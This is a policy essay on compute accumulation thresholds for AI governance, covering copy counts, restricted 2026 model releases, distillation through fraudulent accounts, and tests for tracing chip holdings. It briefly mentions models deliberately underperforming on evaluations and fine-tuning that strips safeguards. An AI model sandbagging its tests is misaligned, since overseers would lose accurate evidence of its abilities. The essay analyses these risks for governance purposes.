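An auditor could measure four things: who may use a model, which safeguards apply to them, how many copies they can run, and what share of the company's compute they direct. The first two come from the company's records of accounts and permissions. The auditor has to count people as well as accounts, because one executive could direct thousands of copies from a single login. Safeguards matter because developers train the public version to refuse dangerous requests, but employees often have a "helpful-only" version with few such limits.

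The number of copies depends on the hardware and the model:

copies = chips × peak speed × share of peak ÷ (operations per token × tokens per second for each copy)

Suppose a group has 10,000 H100s. Each has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so at 10% of peak they together do 10¹⁸ operations a second. The assumed share is lower than the 40% used earlier for training because chips running a model often spend more time waiting for data from memory. If the model needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, the group gets 5 million tokens a second, enough for 100,000 copies that each produce 50 tokens a second.

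A "copy" here means a separate stream of work. The few dozen chips that hold the model once can work on hundreds of requests together, so running 100,000 copies doesn't require storing the model 100,000 times. Each copy can work 168 hours a week, so 100,000 of them put in as many hours as 420,000 people working 40-hour weeks. How much the copies achieve depends on the quality of the model, which the formula doesn't measure.

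The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. A model that needs ten times as many operations per token would give the group only 10,000 copies, while running the chips at 30% of peak would give it 300,000. With the original assumptions, the hardware thresholds from earlier proposals convert as follows:

| Hardware threshold | H100s | Copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI's limit on an unmonitored cluster | 16 | 160 |
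| US remote-access rule of November 2026 | 758 | about 7,600 |
| Diffusion Rule, allocation for one country | about 50,000 | about 500,000 |
| Executive Order 14110, reportable cluster | about 100,000 | about 1 million |

Even the draft treaty's very low limit would allow someone to run 160 copies of a model without telling anyone. That may be harmless with today's models, but it would be more worrying if each copy outperformed a human expert.

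A company's leaders could run many more copies without anyone outside noticing. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, so 10,000 H100s would be less than 0.6% of its compute. If a few executives took that much for a private project, the company's total would stay the same. A rule that allowed any one group to direct up to 1% of the company's compute would let that group run about 174,000 copies, so a useful limit would probably have to be well below 1% at a company of that size. AI companies probably already have most of the records needed to enforce such a limit, because they have to divide scarce chips between teams.

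### The restricted releases of 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but didn't release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes how the company instead offered the model to selected organisations for defensive security work. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access.

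According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos had already found thousands of previously unknown security flaws. A public release would have given attackers the same help as defenders. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepted this reasoning in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), which also reports Anthropic's view that the software industry needed time to prepare. Restricting the model to security researchers closely matches what Forethought had recommended a year earlier for hacking abilities.

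Critics worry that Anthropic itself decided, using its own criteria, which organisations were important enough to protect first. A bank or foreign government outside the programme had to wait, even if it faced the same attackers. There is no sign that Anthropic chose badly, but another company with worse motives could follow the same procedure and give the same explanation. A restricted release is weak evidence that a company is trying to gain power, since a careful company would also restrict a dangerous model.

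The partners also got much less use of the model than the developer had. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and charged participants $125 per million output tokens. The full $100 million would buy 800 billion output tokens, enough to run about 500 copies for a year at 50 tokens a second each, or roughly ten copies for each of the more than 50 organisations. They could pay for more, but a developer with 10,000 H100s to spare could run 100,000 copies of a model like the one in the example above, about 200 times as many as the credits would cover.

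Anthropic relaxed the safeguards for its partners. According to *Project Glasswing*, a third-party summary of the model's safety documentation, automated monitors watched for misuse but did not block trusted defenders' requests. A record of their use would therefore exist, but Anthropic would probably be the one reading it. Anthropic's announcement names the launch partners but does not give the number of its own staff who could use the model or the amount of compute they had. Those figures would matter more for the coup argument than the list of partners.

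Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic later widened the programme to power, water and telecoms companies and healthcare providers, provided they met its security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It still refused to release the model generally until it had "highly robust safeguards" against misuse of the model's hacking abilities.

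By September, Anthropic was giving different users different safeguards as well as different models. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide, describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but it refuses high-risk cybersecurity and life-science requests or passes them to other models. Mythos 5.1 relaxes those limits for vetted organisations. An auditor who checked only who could use the underlying model would find no exclusive access and overlook the vetted organisations' access to its most dangerous abilities.

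### Customers who gather access through many accounts

An outsider can also build up access to a model without the developer's permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude, which means training their own models on its outputs, even though Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, but Anthropic objected because these companies had allegedly used fake accounts to copy a competitor's abilities.

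Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies reached Claude through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' requests. When Anthropic closed one account, a new one took its place.

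A limit on each account would have caught little of this activity, because the average was about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts and must have averaged thousands of exchanges on each, so an account limit might have flagged some of those. But Anthropic had to work out which accounts belonged together to see the whole build-up.

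Anthropic did this by looking for coordination. In the DeepSeek campaign, it found accounts with identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. Across the campaigns, it looked for very large volumes of similar requests about a few abilities valuable for training. Tens of thousands of variations on a request for help with data analysis look suspicious when they come from hundreds of linked accounts, even though a single such request looks innocent. Anthropic also matched technical details of some requests to particular researchers or senior staff at the companies it accused.

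In one case the warning came early enough to be useful, since Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model in the meantime, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic doesn't say how many exchanges had already taken place when it detected the campaign, so it isn't clear how much the detection prevented.

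A larger campaign apparently followed. Lawfare reports that Anthropic, in a letter to US lawmakers, accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is at most about 26 exchanges a day for the average account. If each exchange used 2,000 output tokens, the campaign would have equalled about 300 copies of the model running continuously. A customer can therefore benefit from training its own model on the answers without running many copies, and a threshold based on the number of copies would miss such a distillation campaign unless it was very low.

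In September 2026 three US security agencies published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), which names six Chinese companies, including the four above, and says they extracted billions of tokens from American models. The companies allegedly spread their requests over many providers so that no single one would see the pattern. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs from the advisory, such as accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum use.

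Each supplier sees only part of the total, as with structuring by cloud customers. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*, the agencies want AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers to share information so that they can combine what each one sees. The agencies also recommend stronger identity checks, similar to those Egan and Heim proposed for cloud customers.

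The accusations come from interested parties. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, which it argues the campaigns make more necessary. TechInformed reported in February that none of the three companies named then had responded publicly. Fortune (2026) questioned where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. The agencies' advisory gives the claims more weight, though it may rest partly on data from the same American companies. Anthropic's evidence that the accounts were coordinated seems stronger than its claim that distillation explains a large part of the Chinese companies' progress, because it could observe the accounts directly but only infer what their owners did with the answers.

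Distillation also shortens the leader's period of exclusive access if several companies can use it to copy much of the leading model's ability within months. But Anthropic warns that the copies probably lack the original's safeguards against uses such as biological weapons. Someone mainly worried about a coup might therefore accept a little more copying than someone mainly worried about terrorism.

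### What a numerical threshold would have to specify

No government or research group appears to have published a numerical threshold for model access. Forethought's limits are qualitative, and Anthropic decided for itself how to restrict its 2026 releases. A regulator could set a numerical threshold by combining the measures above. For example, a company might have to notify auditors and legislators when fewer than 20 people can run more than 10,000 copies of a model with its safeguards off, for more than 30 days, while nobody else can use anything comparable. These numbers are only illustrative.

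The time limit is necessary because developers can use a new model before anyone else, and companies often use models internally for months before releasing them. Without a limit, the rule would apply to every new model on its first day. But a six-month limit might miss the most dangerous period if AI research had begun to speed up.

"Comparable" would be the hardest word for drafters to define. They could count an outsider's model as comparable if it scores within a certain margin on tests of hacking, strategy and AI research. Auditors would have to run those tests on internal models, and replace the tests as the best models reached the maximum score. A secretly loyal model could still underperform on purpose, so auditors would also need access to its training data and internal workings.

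An advantage of counting copies instead of chips is that the count rises when software becomes more efficient. If new software halves the operations needed for each token, the same chips run twice as many copies. But the count doesn't reflect how capable the model is. Ten thousand copies of a model that can barely write working software are much less dangerous than a hundred copies of one that can break into a military network, so the regulator would need a lower limit for stronger models.

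A chief executive could get around the threshold of 20 people by giving accounts to 30 loyal subordinates, so the rule would have to count only people the executive can't dismiss, such as outside auditors, independent customers or members of the legislature. These people would also need enough compute to make real use of the model. An auditor who can run ten copies may find out what the model does, but could do little to resist someone running 100,000.

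## Does a large holding predict danger in time?

An accumulation threshold gives a useful warning only if danger tends to follow a large build-up of chips slowly enough for someone to respond. Researchers disagree about whether danger follows and how quickly, and Bommasani (2025) argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that they have no established process for reaching agreement on AI policy.

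### Small dangerous systems and large harmless ones

Most critics write about training thresholds, but their objections apply more strongly to thresholds on holdings, because a building full of chips is one step further from harm than a trained model.

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that the danger of an AI system depends on what it can do, who intends to use it and in what setting, none of which compute measures. They cite the Ukrainian military, which uses large numbers of AI models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. These run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer with roughly a fourteenth of the computing power of an H200. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so it would take about 224 Jetson Orins to match the 16 H100s in MIRI's draft treaty, the lowest limit anyone has proposed. Even that many wouldn't count as a cluster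 if they worked separately.

Biology is another case where small systems might be dangerous. Executive Order 14110 set a lower training threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Sixteen H100s at 40% of peak could reach it in six months. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, notes that the model xTrimoPGLM had already reached six times that level without seeming any riskier than earlier models. The developer of a more dangerous model could also have escaped the lower threshold by keeping biological data under half of the training set.

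Hooker also doubts that compute tracks ability well among general-purpose models. On a public leaderboard, the best score by a model with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

These comparisons probably make compute look less important than it is. Training compute depends on the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text, and Llama-3 8B learned from about four times as much text as Falcon, according to their developers' published figures. Falcon therefore used only about five times as much compute. Llama was also the newer model. The example shows that a good developer can beat a careless one with a fifth of the compute, which matters for where to set a threshold, but it doesn't show that a small developer can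 match the best large one.

Hooker's objection about prediction is harder to answer. Researchers have found fairly regular "scaling laws" relating training compute to how well a model predicts text. Specific abilities, except programming, follow compute much less regularly. No one can therefore use a scaling law to work out how much compute it will take before a model can, say, design a pathogen. Hooker complains that neither the US nor the EU explained why it chose its compute threshold.

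Gupta and Reddie think this failure has political consequences. Officials never said precisely what harm the chip limits were meant to prevent, so nobody could test whether a given limit prevented it, and the limits became something to bargain over. They cite the end of the Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department justified by citing the rule's burden on industry and diplomacy, and the December 2025 decision to let approved Chinese customers buy H200 chips in return for a share of the revenue.

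### What else could trigger a duty

The most popular alternative is to test what a model can do. Gupta and Reddie would define AI weaponisation by intent or by "objective immediate capability" to cause harm. They would measure that capability with tests that cover data and algorithms as well as compute, and that experts keep updating. Hooker would choose several measures to suit the dangers a government says it is worried about, and combine them into a risk index.

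Either would identify a dangerous model better than a chip count. But an official can't test a model that doesn't exist, and an accumulation threshold is supposed to give warning before training. Heim and Koessler also point out that small changes in the wording of a test question can change the result considerably, and that failing to find an ability doesn't prove the model lacks it. They add that a developer can choose favourable tests or train a model to do badly on purpose.

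Heim and Koessler also consider "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better algorithms. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations would count as 3 × 10²⁵ if its methods were three times as efficient as those of a reference model. This would correct the main fault of a raw count, but to calculate it, a regulator would need to know a company's secret methods. Researchers also haven't agreed on which measure of performance to use. For now, Heim and Koessler recommend it only for companies' internal use.

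A regulator could instead base duties for the whole company on a developer's overall activity, such as its annual spending on AI research. Spending figures are available before a model is finished, and they cover experiments and salaries as well as the final training run. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) considers generic developer-level thresholds generally undesirable. A size test based on staff or revenue would cover a large retailer trying out chatbots and miss a small laboratory with a dangerous project. An accumulation threshold is also a kind of developer-level trigger, and it would wrongly cover the retailer too if the retailer owned many chips. It is more likely to catch the small laboratory, provided the laboratory needs a lot of compute.

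### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept much of the criticism. They say training compute correlates with a model's errors in predicting text, which correlate with its abilities, which correlate with risk. None of these correlations is perfect. If each were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the overall correlation would be only about 0.5. Counting holdings adds a fourth link, because an owner may use the chips for something other than training. If that correlation were also 0.8, the overall figure would fall to about 0.4.

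They defend compute as a first filter, an easy test for deciding who gets a closer look. American environmental officials similarly start by checking whether the concentration of a pollutant exceeds a set level, and study the site in detail only if it does. Compute suits this role because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because using less of it to stay under the threshold generally makes the model worse. In the EU, a developer can still argue that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses no systemic risk.

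Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that, although some small models beat larger ones, the leading language models have consistently been those with the most training compute. If a new level of general ability brings a new danger, that danger will probably appear first at a company with an enormous number of chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that aviation regulators can calculate risk from decades of accidents, whereas AI regulators have no comparable record and must use something they can count.

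The filter argument is a good answer to false alarms, because a closer look at the second stage can clear a harmless company. It doesn't help with misses, because a dangerous system trained on 100 chips never reaches the second-stage tests. Heim and Koessler would leave such systems to other rules, which is reasonable for a drone's targeting software but less reasonable for a biological model that no other rule covers.

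The argument also supports reporting rules better than bans. An actor that crosses a reporting threshold faces questions, whereas MIRI's draft treaty usually forbids training above its limit, so a crude measure determines whether a training run is allowed. Heim and Koessler advise against using compute in that way, except where a high threshold affects only a few well-resourced companies.

### How much time a holding leaves

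Suppose a large holding does precede the danger. The warning time is then roughly:

warning time = time to install the chips + compute needed ÷ (chips × speed achieved per chip)

An H100 running at 40% of its peak achieves about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The second part of the formula gives these times for a single training run:

| H100s | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
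| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 758 (12 million TPP) | 38 days | 1 year | 10 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

For the largest clusters, most of the warning time comes from construction. A new site needs a building, cooling, a power connection and chips that other companies also want, so even the fastest projects take months. xAI claims to have built its first cluster of 100,000 chips, in a former factory in Memphis, in 122 days. At that speed, a government that learned of the project on the first day would have about five months before the cluster finished a run of 10²⁶ operations. If it learned only when the machines were switched on, it would have 29 days. Most large sites take longer to build, so early notice should usually give more warning than this.

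Preparation may add time. If experiments and failed attempts bring the total to two to four times the final run, as Egan and Heim estimated, the 29 days would become about two to four months, though a developer copying a known method could skip many of the experiments.

Ten thousand chips need around 10 megawatts, which an existing data centre might have available, but they would take most of a year to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. A warning when the chips are switched on would therefore still be useful, as long as the danger requires a run that large.

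The 758 H100s of the remote-access rule would take a decade to complete such a run, so the rule looks extremely cautious if the danger begins at 10²⁶. If it begins at 10²⁴, as MIRI's drafters fear it might, the same chips would reach that level in 38 days. A customer could rent them from a provider that already has them running. At $1.80 per chip-hour, the price Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024 and called optimistic, the 38-day run would cost about $1.25 million. A notice would be of little use unless it arrived before the rental began.

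The formula works only for an actor whose holdings are growing from a low level. OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents could do 10²⁶ operations in about 40 hours if they all worked on one run. They can't in practice, because the chips are in different places and busy with other work, but a company of that size could start a large secret project without crossing any new threshold. Officials can infer from its holding that it is capable of such a project, but not when one might begin. A rule could require a new notice each time a holding doubled, which would reveal unusual growth but not a change of purpose.

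### How a fixed level ages

All of these times assume that a given ability always takes the same amount of compute. It takes less each year, as developers find better methods. If 10²⁶ operations are needed today and efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, then:

compute needed after *t* years = 10²⁶ ÷ *gᵗ*

Published estimates of *g* range from about 3 to about 60. The table applies them to an ability that initially takes 10²⁶ operations.

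| Yearly gain | Compute needed after two years | H100s that could do it in 29 days | Time for 758 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 10 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | about 11,000 | 14 months |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | about 2,800 | 3.5 months |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10²³ | about 390 | 15 days |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²² | about 28 | 1 day |

If the gain is threefold, a threshold of 100,000 H100s will be badly out of date within two years, but a threshold of 10,000 will still catch most actors who could do the run quickly. If the gain is sixtyfold, the chips needed for the run would fit in four ordinary servers, and no practical accumulation threshold would detect them.

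The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The threefold figure comes from research on initial training, in which a model learns to predict text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives it as 2.83 times a year, equivalent to the halving every eight months that MIRI cited to the US senators. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates models' overall capability from many tests and gets about sixfold. Test scores also reflect improvements made after initial training, which could explain part of the difference. The sixfold figure is uncertain too. In the same paper, a direct check of how much models improved on a fixed compute budget found gains of 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its capability scale, with a median of about 0.4.

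The highest figures, 16 to 60 times, are a MIRI researcher's estimates for catching up, or matching an ability that another developer has already reached. Unlike the first developer, a follower knows that the ability is achievable, can often read how the leader did it, and may be able to train on the leader's outputs.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that many algorithmic improvements save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. The largest runs have been growing about fourfold a year, so some of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may come from running them at a larger scale. If the paper is right, an actor with 758 chips would gain less from the same methods than one with 100,000, and the lower rows of the table would overstate what a small cluster can do.

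Officials can probably rely on a high threshold for some time to warn them of the first appearance of a dangerous ability, because the first developer has to use close to the full amount of computing power. But they can't rely on it to detect a terrorist group that copies the ability two years later. Sastry and colleagues expected hardware and software progress to weaken many compute controls over time, and the catch-up estimates suggest that this could happen very quickly for copied abilities.

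Cheaper hardware makes the problem worse. Heim and Koessler cite research finding that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. They estimate that a training run of 10²⁶ operations cost $70 million in 2024. If training also became three times as efficient each year, achieving the same ability would cost about $4 million two years later. It would cost about $1 million if training became six times as efficient each year.

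### Getting the ability with fewer chips

A developer can also improve a finished model's results by spending more compute on each answer. The model might try a problem many times and keep the best attempt, or reason at greater length. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the training thresholds in the EU, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary code all exclude this compute. In Ansari's hypothetical example, an ability takes 10²⁶ training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps 10²⁴ if it can make many attempts. A cluster of 758 H100s could complete the smaller training run in 38 days.

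This is a smaller problem for accumulation thresholds than it looks, because extra attempts need chips, and a count of holdings includes the chips that run models. By the earlier arithmetic, 758 H100s could run about 7,600 copies of a model. If each problem took 100 attempts, those copies could work on only about 76 problems at once. An actor that wants both high quality and large scale therefore still needs a large holding, which a count of chips would detect even if a training threshold did not.

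According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), another limit is that a method of using extra compute usually stops helping at some point, and getting past that plateau takes substantial research. A group with a model as good as GPT-4 probably couldn't make use of 100,000 times the usual compute per answer. The paper also considers adding a second training threshold below the one at 10²⁶ operations. A regulator could link such a threshold to holdings, for example by covering models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations only when their developer can run them on more than 10,000 H100s.

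Reinforcement learning improves a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding success. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended leaving compute used after initial training out of the count, partly because it was usually around 1% of the total. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, so that advice is dated. Much of the work is running the model to produce attempts, which groups of chips in different places can do over slower connections. The American order's proposed cluster rule counted only hardware with very fast connections, so it could have missed some of this work, while a simple total of an actor's chips would include the chips used for it.

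Copying weakens the case for counting chips more, because an actor can gain a model's abilities without repeating the original training or gathering many chips. A developer that distils a rival's model, as Anthropic accused several Chinese companies of doing, gets part of the benefit of the rival's hardware without appearing to hold it. Someone who steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, gets nearly all of that benefit, as does anyone who downloads weights the developer has published.

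They can also adapt the model with little compute. According to Ansari's survey of hardware controls, fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for initial training. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that is at most 10²³ operations, or about four days on 758 H100s. Fine-tuning can remove the safeguards that the original developer trained into the model. A government watching for large holdings would get no warning of any of this.

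The number of chips an actor holds predicts the scale of what it can do much better than it predicts whether the actor can do one very harmful thing. Someone with stolen weights and 50 chips could get instructions for making a weapon, if the model was able to give them. But running 100,000 copies of the model to break into thousands of organisations at once, or to do the work of a large research laboratory, would take about 10,000 H100s under the assumptions used earlier.

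### Fixed, scheduled and relative levels

A fixed threshold is easy to understand, but it covers more actors each year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed existing training thresholds. They assumed total AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year, then used past patterns to divide it between training and other uses and among models of different sizes. In April 2025, about 30 public models had used more than 10²⁵ operations. The median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 (90% range 103 to 306). For 10²⁶ operations, the number rises from two to a median forecast of 81 (45 to 148).

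The forecasting model reproduced the numbers for 2020 to 2023 within its 90% ranges, but this is a weak test because the researchers had fitted it to data from 2017 to 2023. They also warn that their database omits less notable AI models. The forecast concerns AI models, but more companies are likely to cross a fixed hardware threshold for the same reasons.

Officials could lower the threshold on a schedule instead. It might fall by a factor of three each year, from 100,000 H100s to 33,000 after one year and 11,000 after two. Companies would know the limits in advance, and the threshold would keep up with efficiency if efficiency did triple each year. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, the threshold would be about four times too high after two years. A falling threshold would also cover many more small companies just as chips became cheaper. Heim and Koessler observe that efficiency gains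 can justify lowering a threshold to keep covering the same ability, or raising it to keep the number of regulated companies manageable. They add that society may get better at defending itself, which would make the same ability less dangerous.

A relative threshold moves with the leading models. Kumar and Manning describe a rule that would cover, for the next three months, any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest one so far. They forecast that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. Hooker proposes examining the top 5 to 10% of models each year, ranked on an index that includes more than compute. She compares this to the EU's poverty line, set at 60% of median income so that it rises with wages. A stable number of cases would help a regulator plan its staffing.

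A threshold set as a fraction of the leading developer's computing power would exempt larger and larger clusters as that developer grew, but a model doesn't become safer because someone else has trained a bigger one. For example, a threshold at a tenth of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would be about 174,000 H100s. An actor with 150,000 would be exempt, although it could complete 10²⁶ operations in 19 days.

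Kumar and Manning say the choice depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or the amount relative to the frontier. The relative amount probably matters more for the power grabs that Forethought worries about, since a group is dangerous when others can't match it. But help with a biological weapon is dangerous no matter who else has it. A government worried about both could use a relative threshold for power grabs and a fixed or falling one for biological weapons, though this would make the rule more complicated.

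### Evidence that would favour each side

Officials could measure how long small holders take to catch up. When a leading developer's model first shows a dangerous ability, testers could record how much compute it took, then note when someone first achieves the same ability with a tenth and with a hundredth as much. If the hundredfold reduction usually took four years or more, a high threshold reviewed each year would work reasonably well. The reduction would take 4.2 years if the compute needed fell threefold each year, 2.6 years if it fell sixfold, and a little over one year if it fell sixtyfold.

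Governments could also test a random sample of models from developers below the threshold. Repeatedly finding dangerous abilities would be strong evidence for the views of Hooker and of Gupta and Reddie, especially if the developers hadn't copied a larger model. Finding none would be only modest support for the filter, because tests easily miss such abilities. The sample would have to include specialised biological models, since compute works best as a filter for general chatbots.

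An evaluation of the threshold should also count false alarms. If officials examined 100 large holdings and found only cloud services, advertising systems and known AI companies, the threshold would have given no useful warning, though it might still be worth having as an inexpensive precaution. Finding even one serious, previously unknown project would be much better evidence for counting chips than any correlation between compute and test scores.

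## Can holdings be traced to one actor?

Even a well-chosen threshold will miss an unknown project if its chips are spread across several companies or suppliers. Officials have to decide which holdings belong to one actor, and then get the records needed to add them up.

Mondaq, describing the Diffusion Rule, notes that different companies may own a data centre, guard it, own the chips inside, run their security and use the computing power. A rule therefore has to define which of these companies count as holding the chips.

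### Tests for who counts as one actor

Current US rules and proposals use four tests. The simplest traces a company's ownership up to its ultimate parent. As the law firm Hogan Lovells explains, the United States has applied this test to AI chip exports since November 2023 and kept it after announcing the end of the Diffusion Rule. The test works well for an ordinary corporate group, but a joint venture may have no single parent.

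Another test uses the share of ownership. US officials keep lists of companies that face export restrictions. In September 2025 they adopted the Affiliates Rule, which extends those restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own at least 50%. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that stakes are added together, so the rule covers a company owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another. Adding stakes makes sense for sanctions, but an accumulation threshold shouldn't copy this method unchanged, because two unrelated shareholders aren't one actor. The rule also excludes American companies, even those wholly owned by a listed party.

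The Affiliates Rule has been in force only briefly. The United States suspended it in November 2025 in exchange for China suspending controls on rare-earth minerals, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027.

An investor can also control a company without owning much of it, for example by appointing its directors. The Affiliates Rule doesn't automatically cover such companies. Under the November 2026 remote-access rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security expects customer checks to cover control as well as ownership. According to National Law Review, the bureau wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026)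 describes the licence requirement itself as covering customers owned or controlled by people or companies in the listed countries.

Control is probably the best of the three corporate tests for an accumulation threshold, because it is based on who can decide how the chips are used. It is also the hardest to apply. Anyone can calculate a 50% stake from a share register, but control may depend on private contracts that two officials could interpret differently.

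The fourth test identifies the main user of a facility, regardless of who owns it. The bureau applies this test to older exports, counting a company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's compute. The test covers a tenant that owns no chips, but the official still needs one of the other tests to decide whether two tenants are really the same company.

### One invented group under each test

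Suppose a company called Alder owns 200 chips, which it uses itself. It also has:

- 80% of Birch, which has 400 chips;
- 30% of Cedar, which has 500 chips, while Birch owns another 20% of Cedar;
- 10% of Dogwood, which has 300 chips, and the right to appoint most of Dogwood's directors;
- a contract to rent 600 of the 1,000 chips in a data centre that belongs to Elm, an unrelated company.

| Test | Whose chips count | Total |
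| --- | --- | --- |
| Ultimate parent, if that means a majority owner | Alder, Birch | 600 |
| Ownership of 50% or more, with stakes added | Alder, Birch, Cedar | 1,100 |
| Control, if half the votes is enough | Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood | 1,400 |
| Main user of a facility | Alder, Elm's whole data centre | 1,200 |

With a threshold of 1,000 chips, Alder would have to notify the government under every test except the first. The ownership test's result, however, depends on how indirect stakes are counted. Under the Affiliates Rule's method, all of Birch's 20% stake in Cedar counts because Alder owns most of Birch, which brings Alder's share of Cedar to exactly 50%. Multiplying the stakes instead would give Alder only 80% of that 20%, or 16%. Its share of Cedar would then be 46%, and the group's total would fall back to 600 chips.

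The main-user test wrongly counts 400 of Elm's chips as Alder's, though other customers use them, and misses the 1,200 chips that belong to Birch, Cedar and Dogwood.

A better rule might count every chip that Alder controls or rents, which comes to 2,000. Elm would also count the 600 it rents to Alder. This double counting doesn't matter for a warning, but adding up the reports from all actors would overstate the number of chips in existence.

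### How banks dealt with structuring

American banks have dealt with split transactions for about half a century. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, the Treasury required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. Money launderers responded by sending couriers to several banks with deposits just below that amount. The duty to report fell on the banks, so some courts threw out convictions of customers who had only split their deposits.

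In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split a cash transaction to avoid having it reported, even if the money is legal. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had to prove the customer knew that splitting was illegal, but Congress removed that requirement within months. Banks must also add up the cash transactions they know a customer has made in one day.

The tax authorities also used the law to seize the accounts of small businesses that regularly deposited less than $10,000, including some whose money was legal. They restricted these seizures in 2014, and Congress limited them by law in 2019.

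A law against structuring compute, or splitting it among providers to stay below a threshold, could catch companies that split it for other reasons. AI companies often have ordinary reasons to use several cloud providers, such as price, backup and the shortage of chips. Splitting alone would therefore be weak evidence, and prosecutors would need more, such as messages about staying below the threshold. Even then, the law would punish structuring only after someone had noticed it.

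### Four providers with 300 chips each

Suppose the threshold is 1,000 chips and one customer rents 300 from each of four providers. The customer has 1,200 chips in total, but each provider sees only 300. Even with perfect records, no provider would have anything to report, because 300 is also below warning levels set at 50% and 80% of the threshold (500 and 800 chips).

Ansari notes that nobody combines billing records across providers. Software that detects training from a provider's own measurements also becomes less accurate when the work is spread over several providers. Developers can train one model across distant sites, although the slower connections usually make this less efficient. Running a finished model is easier to divide because each site can hold its own copies. A rule that counts all of an actor's chips, wherever they are, would cover both training and running models, and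 officials would not have to prove that the sites are "linked data centers".

The obvious remedy is for providers to share information about who rents computing power from them and how much. Egan and Heim think their scheme needs this kind of collaboration, and they ask the US government to publish guidance on how providers can share information under antitrust law. Cloud companies compete for the same customers, so they could use this information to divide up the market or coordinate prices.

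There are precedents for letting competitors share information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies could generally share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law, but technical details of an attack are much less commercially sensitive than a list of large customers. A closer model is a 2001 law that protects banks from liability when they share information with each other about suspected money laundering. Congress could protect cloud providers in the same way, but would probably need to limit what they share and how they use it.

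### Comparing customer lists without revealing them

Private set intersection is a cryptographic method that lets two providers find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists. One common version works like this:

1. The providers agree on an identifier for each customer, such as a company registration number, and turn it into a number in the same way.
2. Each provider chooses a secret key and uses it to scramble its own list.
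3. They exchange the scrambled lists, and each scrambles the other's list again with its own key.
4. They compare the results. A customer on both lists has the same final code, because the order of the two scramblings makes no difference.

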